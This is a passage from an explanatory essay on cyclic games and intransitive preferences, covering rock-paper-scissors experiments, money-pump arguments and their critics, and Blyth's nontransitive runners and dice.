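Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested whether people cycle in this way. Students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, played for money in groups of eight. At each moment the software matched every player against the average strategy of the group, not one opponent. The players saw the moves only as A, B and C.

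Players chose by clicking on a triangle whose corners stood for the three moves and whose interior stood for mixtures of them. A heat map on the triangle showed what each point would currently earn, so players could find a good reply without doing any arithmetic.

The experiment used three payoff tables, all with the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In the "stable" game, a draw earned 36 points, a win earned 30 to 60 more, and a loss earned 6 to 12 less. In theory, any cycles in this game should die out. In the "unstable" game, a draw earned 60 points, a win earned 6 to 12 more, and a loss earned 30 to 60 less, and cycles should persist. The third table was the unstable game with a reversed order of which move beats which, so its cycle should run in the opposite direction.

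Cason and colleagues also varied how players could change their strategy. In two conditions, players could change it at any time, either instantly or slowly, taking ten seconds to move from one corner to another. In the other two, each three-minute period was divided into 20 nine-second rounds, and players chose a mixture for each round in one condition and a single move in the other. Each of the 11 sessions had 25 periods, and six sessions supplied data for each of the nine combinations of payoff table and condition.

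To measure the cycles, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average strategy crossed it in each direction. Their index is 1 if every crossing is anticlockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and 0 if the two balance. Wang, Zhu and Xu found two mistakes in the counting procedure in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013), and the original researchers confirmed them. The results below correct both mistakes.

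| How players changed strategy | Stable game | Unstable game | Reversed unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously, slowly | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| Continuously, at once | 0.65 | 0.94 | not tested |
| In rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.79 | not tested |
| In rounds, single moves only | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.79 | not tested |

In the slow condition of the unstable game, groups completed about eight cycles in three minutes and never crossed the line backwards. Reversing the payoffs reversed the direction, as predicted. In the stable game, the cycles were smaller but, surprisingly, did not die out in the continuous conditions. Cason and colleagues suggest that imprecise replies and large jumps between strategies could keep them going.

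The two non-significant results are open to some doubt. When Wang, Zhu and Xu moved the inner end of the line away from the equilibrium, they found significant cycles in those conditions too. They chose the new positions by searching the whole triangle, which makes a significant result more likely, but these positions were close to the groups' actual average play.

Cycling among strategies did not lower the players' average score. In the unstable games they earned between 48.8 and 50.7 points, compared with 48 at the equilibrium. Draws earned almost as many points as wins in these games, and draws are more common when most of the group is playing the same move.

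Poddiakov lists this experiment among the few in which psychologists and economists have let people choose between "objectively intransitive" options. The moves do beat one another in a circle, but the heat map showed one payoff at a time for each point on the triangle, so the players saw a transitive ranking that kept changing. For example, if half the group was playing rock in the unstable game and the rest was evenly divided, paper would earn 58.5, rock 46.5 and scissors 33. The experiment shows that a group can cycle as one would expect if its members simply wanted more points, although nobody tested whether every participant had transitive preferences.

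A population can cycle without anyone calculating a best reply. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, paired at random each round. The students learned only their own result and their opponent's move. Overall they played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which looks almost random. But the groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper and then to slightly too much scissors, with a full cycle taking between 30 and 60 rounds on average.

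The researchers attributed this drift to habit. Winners tended to repeat their move. Losers tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last move, except when a win was worth barely more than a draw. A model with only these tendencies, measured from the students' play, predicted an average of 0.026 cycles per round for the standard payoffs, and the observed average was 0.027.

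### Cyclic games and cyclic preferences

A cycle in the game and a cycle in someone's preferences can occur together or separately. If two players each name 1, 2 or 3 and the higher number wins, the game has no cycle, because 3 beats both 2 and 1, and 2 beats 1.

| | The player's preferences have no cycle | The player's preferences have a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **"Beats" has a cycle** | A rock-paper-scissors player who simply wants to win | A rock-paper-scissors player who thinks the opponent's three moves equally likely, but still prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors |
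| **"Beats" has no cycle** | A player of the number game who simply wants to win | A player of the number game who prefers fish to meat, meat to milk, and milk to fish |

Piotrowski and Makowski, in *Cat's Dilemma*, take these food preferences from the diary of Hugo Steinhaus, who recorded that a man named Pitts had observed a cat choosing this way whenever he offered it two of the three foods. They point out that the cat gets a balanced diet, eating each food a third of the time if each pair turns up equally often. They conclude that people are too quick to regard intransitive preferences as undesirable, though they also find that whenever a balanced diet is possible, the cat could get one by choosing partly at random in a way that has no cycle.

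The argument from the game to the player is about the player in the top right cell. Such a person could exist, but under this player's belief all three moves have an expected payoff of zero, so wanting to win gives no reason to prefer one move to another. The three preferences would have to come from something else, such as liking some moves more than others regardless of the result.

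## What the money-pump argument needs in order to work

A rock-paper-scissors player who only wants to win can pay repeated fees to switch moves and end up back with the original move. This isn't a money pump, although it looks like one.

### The department head's offers

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, published the first story of this kind, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A man called Mr. S. can have one of three university jobs:

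- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

He prefers A to B because the extra prestige matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

The department head knows all this and offers to improve Mr. S.'s position for a small payment. If Mr. S. starts with C, the trades go as follows.

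| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Fee | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, assistant professor | B, associate professor | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | B, associate professor | A, full professor | $25 | $50 |
| 3 | A, full professor | C, assistant professor | $25 | $75 |

The original story ends during the third offer. If Mr. S. pays the same fee again, he is back where he started, but with $75 less. He still prefers B to C, so the department head can begin another round.

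### The premises

The story works only if five things are true:

1. One agent makes all the trades.
2. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout.
3. The agent ends with the same option as at the start, apart from the money.
4. The agent will pay something for each preferred swap.
5. The agent has no reason to refuse a swap that leads to a preferred option.

The money-pump argument requires a single agent to make all the trades. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a husband and wife who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A dealer can swap A for B with the wife, B for C with the husband, and C for A with the wife again, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither of them has cyclic preferences, much as voters with transitive rankings can produce a cycle of majorities.

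The money-pump argument needs the agent's preferences to stay fixed, because choices made at different times could otherwise come from different rankings, each of them transitive. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat a preference as a lasting disposition, and particular choices only as evidence of it. They would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who changes moves from round to round may be acting on a different transitive ranking each time.

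Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another does so by some margin, and so would pay at least a small fee to get it. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that would refuse even this. There is a limit to how small a probability anyone can physically produce, so an agent's preferences could be too weak for it to accept any lottery an exploiter could run. Such an agent would keep trading around the cycle for free but would never pay. This exception is real but narrow, and the post acknowledges that the agent would be almost indistinguishable from one that was indifferent among the three options.

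### Seeing the trades coming

The most disputed premise is that the agent has no reason to refuse a swap. Preferring one option to another does not settle whether to accept a swap when more offers will follow. People sometimes move from a good flat to a worse one as a step towards a house they like better, and they can turn down an attractive swap because of where it leads. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who saw what the exploiter was doing could stop trading.

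Defenders of the argument accept that the agent must know all the offers in advance. As Rabinowicz says, even a perfectly rational person can lose to an opponent who knows more, so such a loss is not evidence of irrationality.

Suppose, then, that Mr. S. starts with A and that the department head announces three offers. The first is to swap A for C. If he accepts, the second is to swap C for B, and if he accepts that too, the third is to swap B for A at a cost of $25. Only the last swap has a fee, which is enough for the argument. Mr. S. prefers A less $25 to B, and he prefers C to A less $25. He can work out what to do by backward induction, which means predicting his last choice and reasoning back to the first:

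1. At the third offer he would hold B, and he would pay $25 for A.
2. So accepting the second offer would eventually leave him with A less $25, while refusing it would leave him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. So accepting the first offer would leave him with C, while refusing it would leave him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

Mr. S. makes one free swap and stops. His preferences are still cyclic, but he has lost nothing.

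### The persistent exploiter

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who reason like this. The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, and makes three offers in all whatever happens. In a simplified version with a single fee, Mr. S.'s final job depends only on how many swaps he makes:

| Swaps made | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A less $25 |

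Mr. S. prefers each result to the one above it, so he will accept the last offer whatever he holds. He knows this when he considers the second offer, so he knows that accepting it will mean one more swap in total, and he accepts that too. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. He can predict that if he refused it, he would still make the other two swaps and end up with B, and he would rather have A less $25. He therefore makes all three swaps and pays to end up with the job he started with.

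This reasoning requires Mr. S. to assume that he would choose rationally after refusing an offer, even though he considers the refusal irrational, yet somebody who has just made one mistake might well make another. Rabinowicz replied that in a short series of offers, an agent who began with firm confidence in their own reasoning could dismiss a lapse as an isolated mistake. But Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that some agents begin with less confidence, which a single lapse might destroy.

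### Dougherty's ice cream

Dougherty's own pump does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller makes three offers, which don't depend on one another:

- a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money;
- a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry;
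- a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate.

Jones does better by accepting each offer, whatever she does about the other two. For instance, if she refuses only the first, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour and slightly less money. Accepting the first offer means giving up a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, which is a swap she likes. This is the same reasoning as in strategic dominance, with her own other decisions in place of an opponent's moves.

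So Jones accepts all three offers and pays to end up with what she started with. She can foresee this, but refusing any one of the offers would leave her with a collection she likes less.

Dougherty acknowledges two limits. Jones's preferences between flavours must not depend on how much of each she already has, so the pump doesn't apply to things people can have only one of, such as Mr. S.'s job. Her decision about one offer must also not affect her later decisions. If refusing the first offer would cause her to refuse the others, she should refuse it and keep her money.

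### Paying at the start

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid both sets of problems by putting the payment first. Mr. S. again starts with A and knows all three offers. The offers stop as soon as he accepts one.

| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $25 and keep A | A less $25 | B, through offer 2 | Accepts |
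| 2. Swap A for B | B | C, through offer 3 | Would accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Would accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the third offer Mr. S. would take C, because he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $25 and B, and he pays the $25 because he prefers A less $25 to B. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but he knows he wouldn't refuse the later ones.

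Here Mr. S. doesn't need to trust himself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then still trust himself when he reached the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, he would expect to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A less $25 to B, refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

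The loss can be large. If one more cent never reverses any of Mr. S.'s preferences, the exploiter can add offers with prices a cent apart until the first payment is more than a million dollars.

Mr. S. might still decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision, a policy that Edward McClennen defended and called resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer arrives, Mr. S. will still prefer C to A, so he can keep to the plan only by acting against his preference. If making the plan changes what he prefers, he escapes the pump by giving up the cycle, which does not defend cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz views resolute choice more favourably, and regards this kind of self-control as desirable but not rationally required.

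### What Gustafsson thinks the argument proves

Gustafsson uses the pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He does not claim that they are likely to be expensive, or that people without them do better in life. His argument relies on the details of the pump and on two principles about rationality. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, because rationality should not be a matter of luck.

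The number of dishonest department heads doesn't matter by this standard. The argument also doesn't settle whether people or AI systems with cyclic preferences would lose money in practice.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited even with foresight, but denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. He thinks it also matters whether the agent has good grounds for them. He compares them with the beliefs of someone who expects to be brainwashed and so distrusts their own future opinions. A bookmaker could exploit this person with a series of bets, although the distrust is entirely reasonable. Rabinowicz recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because Mr. S. doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper.

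Davidson and colleagues also gave an argument that involves no trading. They wrote that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. can't make such a choice among A, B and C, because he prefers one of the others to each of them. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs may not determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. Mr. S. might be content with A when he can have any of the three jobs, even though he would take C if only A and C were on offer.

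### Momentary states and whole histories

Whether an agent has returned to the starting option depends on what counts as an option. Suppose options are momentary states, and Mr. S. cares only about his current state. If that state is just his job, then after going from C to B to A and back to C, he has lost nothing he cares about. The trip is a loss only if the state also includes his money, but then he hasn't returned to the same state. He had, say, C and $100, and now he has C and $25, which he likes less.

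The options could instead be whole histories, which include everything that happens along the way. A woman might borrow paintings from a gallery and pay $25 a month to exchange the one on her wall. She goes from a portrait to a landscape, then to a still life, then back to the portrait. She has paid $75 and has the same painting as before, but she has had the variety she wanted. She may well prefer this history to one in which she kept both the portrait and the $75, and her preferences among histories can be transitive.

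Without some limit, anyone could use this defence. Mr. S. could claim to value being an assistant professor after having held the other ranks, and no series of choices would show that someone's preferences were cyclic. Levy makes this point, following the philosopher John Broome, but also gives Broome's example of a case where a finer description is reasonable. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. Staying at home is therefore a different option for him in each case, and his preferences have no cycle.

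Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This rule lets Maurice count cowardice as a difference, but nobody can escape a cycle merely by pointing out that they rejected a different option each time. Applying the rule requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, so the money-pump argument can't rest on the formal structure of preferences alone.

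The pump is most convincing when all the trades concern a single later outcome. Suppose the three jobs begin in September and Mr. S. spends an afternoon in May exchanging contracts. He ends up with the contract he started with, having paid $75 and worked in none of the jobs. If he cares only about his September job and his money, the trades have just lost him $75. Someone who enjoyed haggling might think the fees were worth paying, but that would be a preference about the afternoon, not about the jobs.

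### Trying to pump a rock-paper-scissors player

Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the player can change moves for a fee c, measured in the same units. The opponent has shown scissors and can't change it, and the player is holding paper. Changing to rock turns a loss into a win, so it is worth the fee if c is below 2. After that, the player won't pay for another change, because rock is already the best move.

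A dealer who offered only one step at a time might collect two fees, one for changing from paper to scissors and another for scissors to rock. The player would then refuse to change from rock back to paper. Each fee must be less than the improvement of 1 that it buys, so the player still ends up better off. If the opponent's throw is hidden and the player thinks all three moves are equally likely, the player won't pay for any change.

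The case is more interesting when the opponent can also change moves. Each player can see the other's current move, and whenever the player is winning, the opponent switches to the move that beats the player's.

| Player holds | Opponent shows | Payoff if play began now | Player pays c and changes to | New payoff, before fees | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | paper | −1 | scissors | 1 | c |
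| scissors | rock | −1 | paper | 1 | 2c |
| paper | scissors | −1 | rock | 1 | 3c |

The player started with rock, has paid three fees and is holding rock again. This looks very much like what happened to Mr. S.

But the player started with rock against paper, which loses, and now has rock against scissors, which wins. These are different options, so the money-pump argument fails at its premise that the agent ends with the option it started with. Each fee changed the player's payoff from −1 to 1 when the player paid it. If c is 0.1 and play begins now, the player receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, compared with −1 for keeping rock against paper.

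Davidson and colleagues treat a similar case in the same way. They say that if someone values x differently at two times, x at the first time and x at the second are different alternatives, so the apparent cycle disappears. Unrestricted redescription could excuse any cycle, but this redescription passes Gustafsson's test, because rationality plainly does not require a player to be indifferent between winning and losing.

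Now suppose that the opponent changes to paper once more before play begins. The player really does have the original option again, rock against paper, and with c at 0.1 has 0.3 less than before. But the player didn't get there by making swaps alone:

| Steps | Change in the player's position |
|---|---|
| Three paid changes by the player, at 2 − 0.1 each | +5.7 |
| Three changes by the opponent, at −2 each | −6.0 |
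| Total | −0.3 |

In a money pump, the agent accepts every step round the circle because it leads to a preferred option. Here the player chose only the steps that were improvements, and the opponent imposed the others. (A bettor who backs the likelier winner of each pair also faces a new opponent with each offer, although the bettor chooses between the two.)

The player mistakenly expected play to begin before the opponent moved again. Anyone who knew that the opponent would always move last would refuse to pay, since every move would lose. The premise that the agent has no reason to refuse therefore fails in this version. The player had a good reason but didn't know it, and paid because of a forecasting error.

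Paying may not even have been a mistake. Suppose this is the player's last chance to change, and the opponent will move again with probability q. Before the fee, paying to change raises the player's expected payoff by 2(1 − q), so a fee of 0.1 is worth paying if q is below 0.95. A player who pays in that case and then loses has only been unlucky.

The player would stop losing if they knew what the opponent was going to do. Mr. S. knows about every offer in the upfront pump and still pays, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A less $25 to B. A player who wants to win can't have cyclic preferences like these among the same three options, so no series of offers announced in advance could exploit them in this way.

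## Choosing the likelier winner from each pair

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's throw doesn't depend on which moves the player is comparing. The case is harder when a rival gets whatever the player turns down, as in Klimenko's version of the game, because a sensible person's choices can then form a cycle.

### Runners and portfolios

The statistician Colin Blyth described a case of this kind in 1972. Three runners race in pairs, and before each race a bettor may back either runner for a fixed prize. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) discusses the example and reports a set of numbers that Blyth constructed for such cycles. Here they are treated as times in minutes, with two of the labels swapped:

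| Runner | Time |
|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes with probability 0.6, otherwise 5 |
| B | always 3 minutes |
| C | 1 minute with probability 0.4, otherwise 4 |

A beats B whenever A takes 2 minutes, which has probability 0.6. B beats C whenever C takes 4 minutes, which also has probability 0.6. C beats A whenever C takes 1 minute, or when C takes 4 and A takes 5, so the probability that C beats A is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

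Someone who wants the prize should therefore back A in a race against B, B in a race against C, and C in a race against A. These choices look just like Mr. S.'s preferences among the three jobs if we write down only the letters.

The economists David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy (2020) describe a similar case, in which a broker earns a reward if her portfolio pays more than a rival's. With the three portfolios from earlier, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A broker who trusted transitivity might infer from the first two choices that she should pick A over C. She would then win with probability 4/9 instead of 5/9.

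If she can pick from all three and her pick has to beat both of the others, A is the best choice. It has a 4/9 chance of paying the most, compared with 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. So she picks C when only A and C are available, but A when B is available too.

The bettor and the broker both face a comparative choice, in which the value of the option they take depends on the one they reject. Poddiakov has composed four chess positions that create the same kind of choice. White's position A is stronger than Black's position B, B is stronger than White's position C, C is stronger than Black's position D, and D is stronger than A. If a player could choose a side in each game and leave the other to the opponent, the player's choices would form a cycle.

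Such games are rare, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit remark, because whoever chooses first has an obvious advantage. Organisers usually remove the advantage by having players draw lots or take turns, as chess players do for the white pieces. Another solution is to add a third strategy and have both players choose simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### A better bet than what?

Blyth called his example a paradox, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit disagree. The bettor always prefers to back the runner more likely to win, who is A in a race between A and B, and C in a race between A and C. They argue that calling A "a better bet than B" is meaningless without naming the race. If C is already in the race and the bettor must choose A or B to run against C, A is the worse bet, because with the times above, A beats C with probability 0.36 and B beats C with probability 0.6.

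The best bet can depend on who else is running even when there is no cycle. Another of Blyth's examples has three possible finishing orders:

| Probability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A | B | C |
| 0.35 | B | A | C |
| 0.40 | C | A | B |

Suppose runner A finishes ahead of B with probability 0.65 and ahead of C with probability 0.6, and B finishes ahead of C with probability 0.6. The relation "is more likely to finish ahead of" is transitive here, with A at the top and C at the bottom. But if all three run, C is the most likely to win, with probability 0.40, and A is the least likely, with probability 0.25. A bettor should back A in a race between A and C, but switch to C if B joins.

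The one real disadvantage Bar-Hillel and Margalit find in the cycle is that whoever arranges the races can favour a particular runner. When "beats" is transitive, the strongest runner is the favourite against any opponent, but with a cycle the organiser can make any of the three the favourite or the underdog by choosing that runner's opponent. This matters to the runners, but not much to a bettor who can back either runner.

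### Trying to pump the bettor

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. Independent running times can have these probabilities because 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.65 is less than 1, as Trybuła's condition requires. The prize is $100, A is about to race B, and the bettor has backed A.

A dealer points out that C usually beats A and offers, for a small fee, to swap the bettor's ticket on A for one on C. The bettor refuses because C isn't in the race.

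The dealer could make a better offer by replacing B with C in the race and letting the bettor back C. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that this is worth paying for, since it raises the chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65. But the bettor won't then pay for another change, because no other race offers a better chance.

A dealer could collect two fees by offering the races in order. The table assumes that the bettor values a bet at its expected winnings.

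| Ticket held | Ticket offered | Change in expected winnings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, racing B | B, racing C | from $55 to $60 | pays up to $5 |
| B, racing C | C, racing A | from $60 to $65 | pays up to $5 |
| C, racing A | A, racing B | from $65 to $55 | refuses |

The bettor has paid at most $10 in fees and gained $10 in expected winnings. The dealer would have to pay the bettor at least $10 to take back the first ticket, which would refund the fees. Mr. S., by contrast, pays for the last trade in his cycle as willingly as for the others.

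If all three favourites had the same chance of winning, the bettor would be indifferent among the tickets and would pay nothing to exchange one for another. The bettor's preferences can't form a cycle under other probabilities either, because each ticket has one probability of winning the prize and the bettor ranks the tickets by that number.

### A reader who thought he was a money pump

A LessWrong reader raised a version of this problem that looks more threatening. Team A always loses to B, B always loses to C, and C always loses to A. In each match, he can bet a dollar at even odds on either team. He picks B when it plays A, C when it plays B, and A when it plays C. He would pay up to a dollar to get his pick each time, so it seemed to him that he had become a money pump.

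He should pay at most a dollar to choose his team if a coin toss would otherwise decide it. Choosing wins him a dollar for certain, while the coin toss gives him an even chance of winning or losing a dollar, which averages to zero.

Suppose he pays 50 cents for each choice. If the teams play all three matches, he wins $3 and pays $1.50, so he is $1.50 ahead. All three choices were useful to him, and the people who bet against him covered what he paid for them.

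He can lose money only if some of the matches never take place. Suppose he pays to back B against A and C against B, but the promoter cancels both matches. Only the third match is played, so he wins $1 after paying $1.50 in total.

But he wouldn't have agreed to the cancellations. After paying the first fee, he held a bet that was certain to win a dollar, so he had no reason to pay another 50 cents to swap it for another bet that would also win a dollar. If the promoter cancels the match anyway and keeps the fee, the cancellation causes the loss. The promoter could do this with only two teams, by cancelling the match between A and B twice and charging 50 cents each time to back B. The reader would lose just as much, even though that version has no cycle. If he knew in advance that only the last match would take place, he would pay only the last fee and come out 50 cents ahead.

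Someone who has three nontransitive dice and just wants to roll the highest number possible doesn't need to beat another die, so they could rank the dice by average roll, as with Efron's set. The same reader thought this person too would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Where the money comes from when players swap dice

Poddiakov goes further and argues that with nontransitive dice the money pump can run in reverse. He imagines a game in which players may buy and sell dice. A player who keeps buying the die with the advantage makes cyclic choices and, in Poddiakov's view, gains money by doing so, while people who choose transitively lose.

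With Efron's dice, labeled as before, B beats A, C beats B, D beats C, and A beats D, each with probability 2/3. If each player stakes $3 on a roll, the player with the stronger die gains an average of $1 per roll.

Suppose Pat holds D and Quinn holds A, so Pat expects to lose $1. Pat buys B from a dealer for 50 cents and now expects to win $1. This is a good purchase, and the gain comes from Quinn, who now loses more of the rolls. Pat will keep winning as long as Quinn keeps A and continues to bet.

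Quinn could also buy a die. If both of them keep buying before anyone rolls, this is what happens:

| Buyer | Pat then holds | Quinn then holds | Player with the advantage | Total paid to the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | D | A | Quinn | $0 |
| Pat | B | A | Pat | $0.50 |
| Quinn | B | C | Quinn | $1.00 |
| Pat | D | C | Pat | $1.50 |
| Quinn | D | A | Quinn | $2.00 |

Both players have their original dice again, and each has lost a dollar to the dealer. Every purchase improved the buyer's position, but the other player's next purchase undid the improvement.

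The players might trade with each other instead. If Pat has D and Quinn has A, exchanging the dice raises Pat's expected winnings by $2 and lowers Quinn's by $2. If both know the odds, Pat would pay at most $2 and Quinn would accept no less, so neither can profit. Pat can profit only if Quinn underestimates what the advantage is worth.

So when a player makes money by swapping dice, the money comes from an opponent who accepts losing bets or sells an advantage for less than it is worth. Poddiakov is right that people who don't understand the dice are likely to lose. He cites the psychologist George Howard, whose students bet their own money on nontransitive dice and assumed that one die must be the best. Anyone who picks a favourite die and lets the opponent choose second will face the die that beats it.

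These students' mistake was a false belief about probabilities, not their transitive preferences. The opponent who beats them also prefers winning money to breaking even and breaking even to losing it. Poddiakov accepts this, writing that in such games the only way to keep one's preferences transitive is to choose among the dice intransitively.

### Whether "A" is one option or several

The broker doesn't lose money, then, but someone might still use her to argue that rational preferences can cycle:

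1. It is sensible for her to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.
2. What she picks is what she prefers.
3. The A that she picks over B is the same option as the A that she rejects for C, and the same goes for B and C.
4. So sensible preferences can cycle.

The first premise is hard to dispute because, given how the broker earns her reward, any other set of picks would lower her chances in at least one pair.

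Bar-Hillel and Margalit question whether choosing one option over another shows a preference between them. If Jane goes to the Park cinema rather than the Lane, she may prefer the film, the building or the starting time, or she may be wrong about which film is showing where. A chess player who wants to win has to choose between moves, but we can't infer that the player has preferences among the moves themselves. They suggest that choices may sometimes cycle although preferences never do. They admit that this would be hard to establish, since they have no way to find out what someone prefers apart from what the person chooses.

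Poddiakov suspects that the distinction serves as a "lifebuoy" for the transitivity axiom. This complaint would be fair if decision theorists could defend the axiom against any choice that seemed to violate it by denying that the choice expressed a preference. But the broker's preferences can be transitive even if her choices always express them, because the third premise is false.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron removes the cycle by describing each option in full. The broker picks "A against B" in the first choice and rejects "A against C" in the last. These are different options, with different chances of a reward. All the positions she could be in, including those where she has to beat both of the other portfolios, can be ranked in a single order.

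| The broker's position | Chance of the reward |
|---|---|
| A against B; B against C | 6/9 |
| C against A | 5/9 |
| A against C; A against both | 4/9 |
| B against A; C against B; C against both | 3/9 |
| B against both | 2/9 |

In every choice described so far, she takes whichever available position is highest in this table.

Butler and Blavatskyy object that this changes the subject. They cite *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which defines transitivity through separate pairs. If someone prefers A when comparing A with B, and B when comparing B with C, transitivity requires them to prefer A when comparing A with C. By this definition, a cycle of choices violates transitivity even though each choice involves a different pair.

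Bar-Hillel and Margalit also quote this definition, and think it better than vaguer ones because it includes the pair in which someone expresses each preference. But it leaves open what counts as the same option A. Dougherty's Jones gets the same pint of strawberry ice cream whether she turned down vanilla or chocolate, but the broker gets a 6/9 chance of a reward if she turned down B and a 4/9 chance if she turned down C. Luce and Raiffa's definition allows the rejected alternative to change between comparisons, but it doesn't follow that a prospect remains the same option when its chance of yielding the reward changes.

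### How much redescription to allow

Butler and Blavatskyy's more serious objection is that free redescription makes the transitivity axiom empty. The economist Paul Anand had made this objection before them. In 1990 he set out what he called a translation theorem: any intransitive behaviour can be redescribed as transitive, and vice versa. In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993), he argues that rationality does not require transitive preferences.

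If we label each option with the choice it appears in, no option appears in two choices, so the choices can't form a cycle. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter treats whole histories as the options, and so excuses an agent that pays to go round a cycle forever.

An example makes the second half clearer. A waiter offers a customer three choices, and each time she takes the first of the two drinks:

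| The customer takes | and refuses |
|---|---|
| tea in a red cup | coffee in a blue cup |
| coffee in a blue cup | water in a green cup |
| tea in a green cup | water in a red cup |

She takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water, so her choices are transitive when described by drink. The same choices form a cycle when described by cup, because she takes red over blue, blue over green, and green over red.

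Anand concluded that unless people agree beforehand on what counts as an option, they can treat the same behaviour as either obeying or breaking the axiom. He also considered letting the agent's own concerns define what counts as an option, so that anything the agent cares about becomes part of it. He objected that nobody could then test whether people satisfy the axiom, because one could explain away any violation by attributing a suitable concern to the agent.

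He is right that the axiom rules out no behaviour without some view about what the options are. But the argument that the broker has cyclic preferences also depends on such a view, because it describes her options as portfolios rather than chances of a reward. If descriptions are arbitrary, she is no more a counterexample to transitivity than the customer with the cups. If some descriptions are better than others, anyone who uses her as a counterexample has to explain why the names of the portfolios matter more than her chance of being paid.

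Broome's reply to the charge of emptiness is to limit redescription. He allows us to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. (The rule that Gustafsson uses to decide when an agent has returned to the same outcome is close to this one.) It gives clear answers in the cases so far:

- **The broker's reward.** A 6/9 chance of a reward is better than a 4/9 chance of the same reward, so "A against B" and "A against C" are different options.
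- **The runners.** A ticket on A is worth more if A is racing B than if A is racing C, so these are also different options.
- **The cups.** If the customer only wants something to drink, the colour of the cup doesn't justify a preference. Tea in a red cup and tea in a green cup are the same option, and her choices are transitive.

Applying the rule requires judging which differences matter. Anand wanted the axiom to be usable without examining every case, and Broome's version isn't. People will disagree about whether some differences matter, but almost everyone would agree that a better chance of a prize is worth preferring.

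Butler and Blavatskyy show that a sensible person can choose in a circle among portfolios, dice or runners, so an observer who uses transitivity to predict the third pick from the first two will be wrong. Researchers who record only the names of the options could easily mistake such a person for someone with cyclic preferences. But the example doesn't show that the broker has cyclic preferences among the prospects she is actually choosing between.

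### Why pies are different from runners

Blyth also applied his criterion to food, following an example by the mathematician Paul Halmos. Suppose the quality of a cafeteria's pies varies from day to day. Apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry is usually tastier than cherry, and cherry is usually tastier than apple. Blyth asked why a customer shouldn't prefer apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, when the preferred pie in each pair will probably give more satisfaction.

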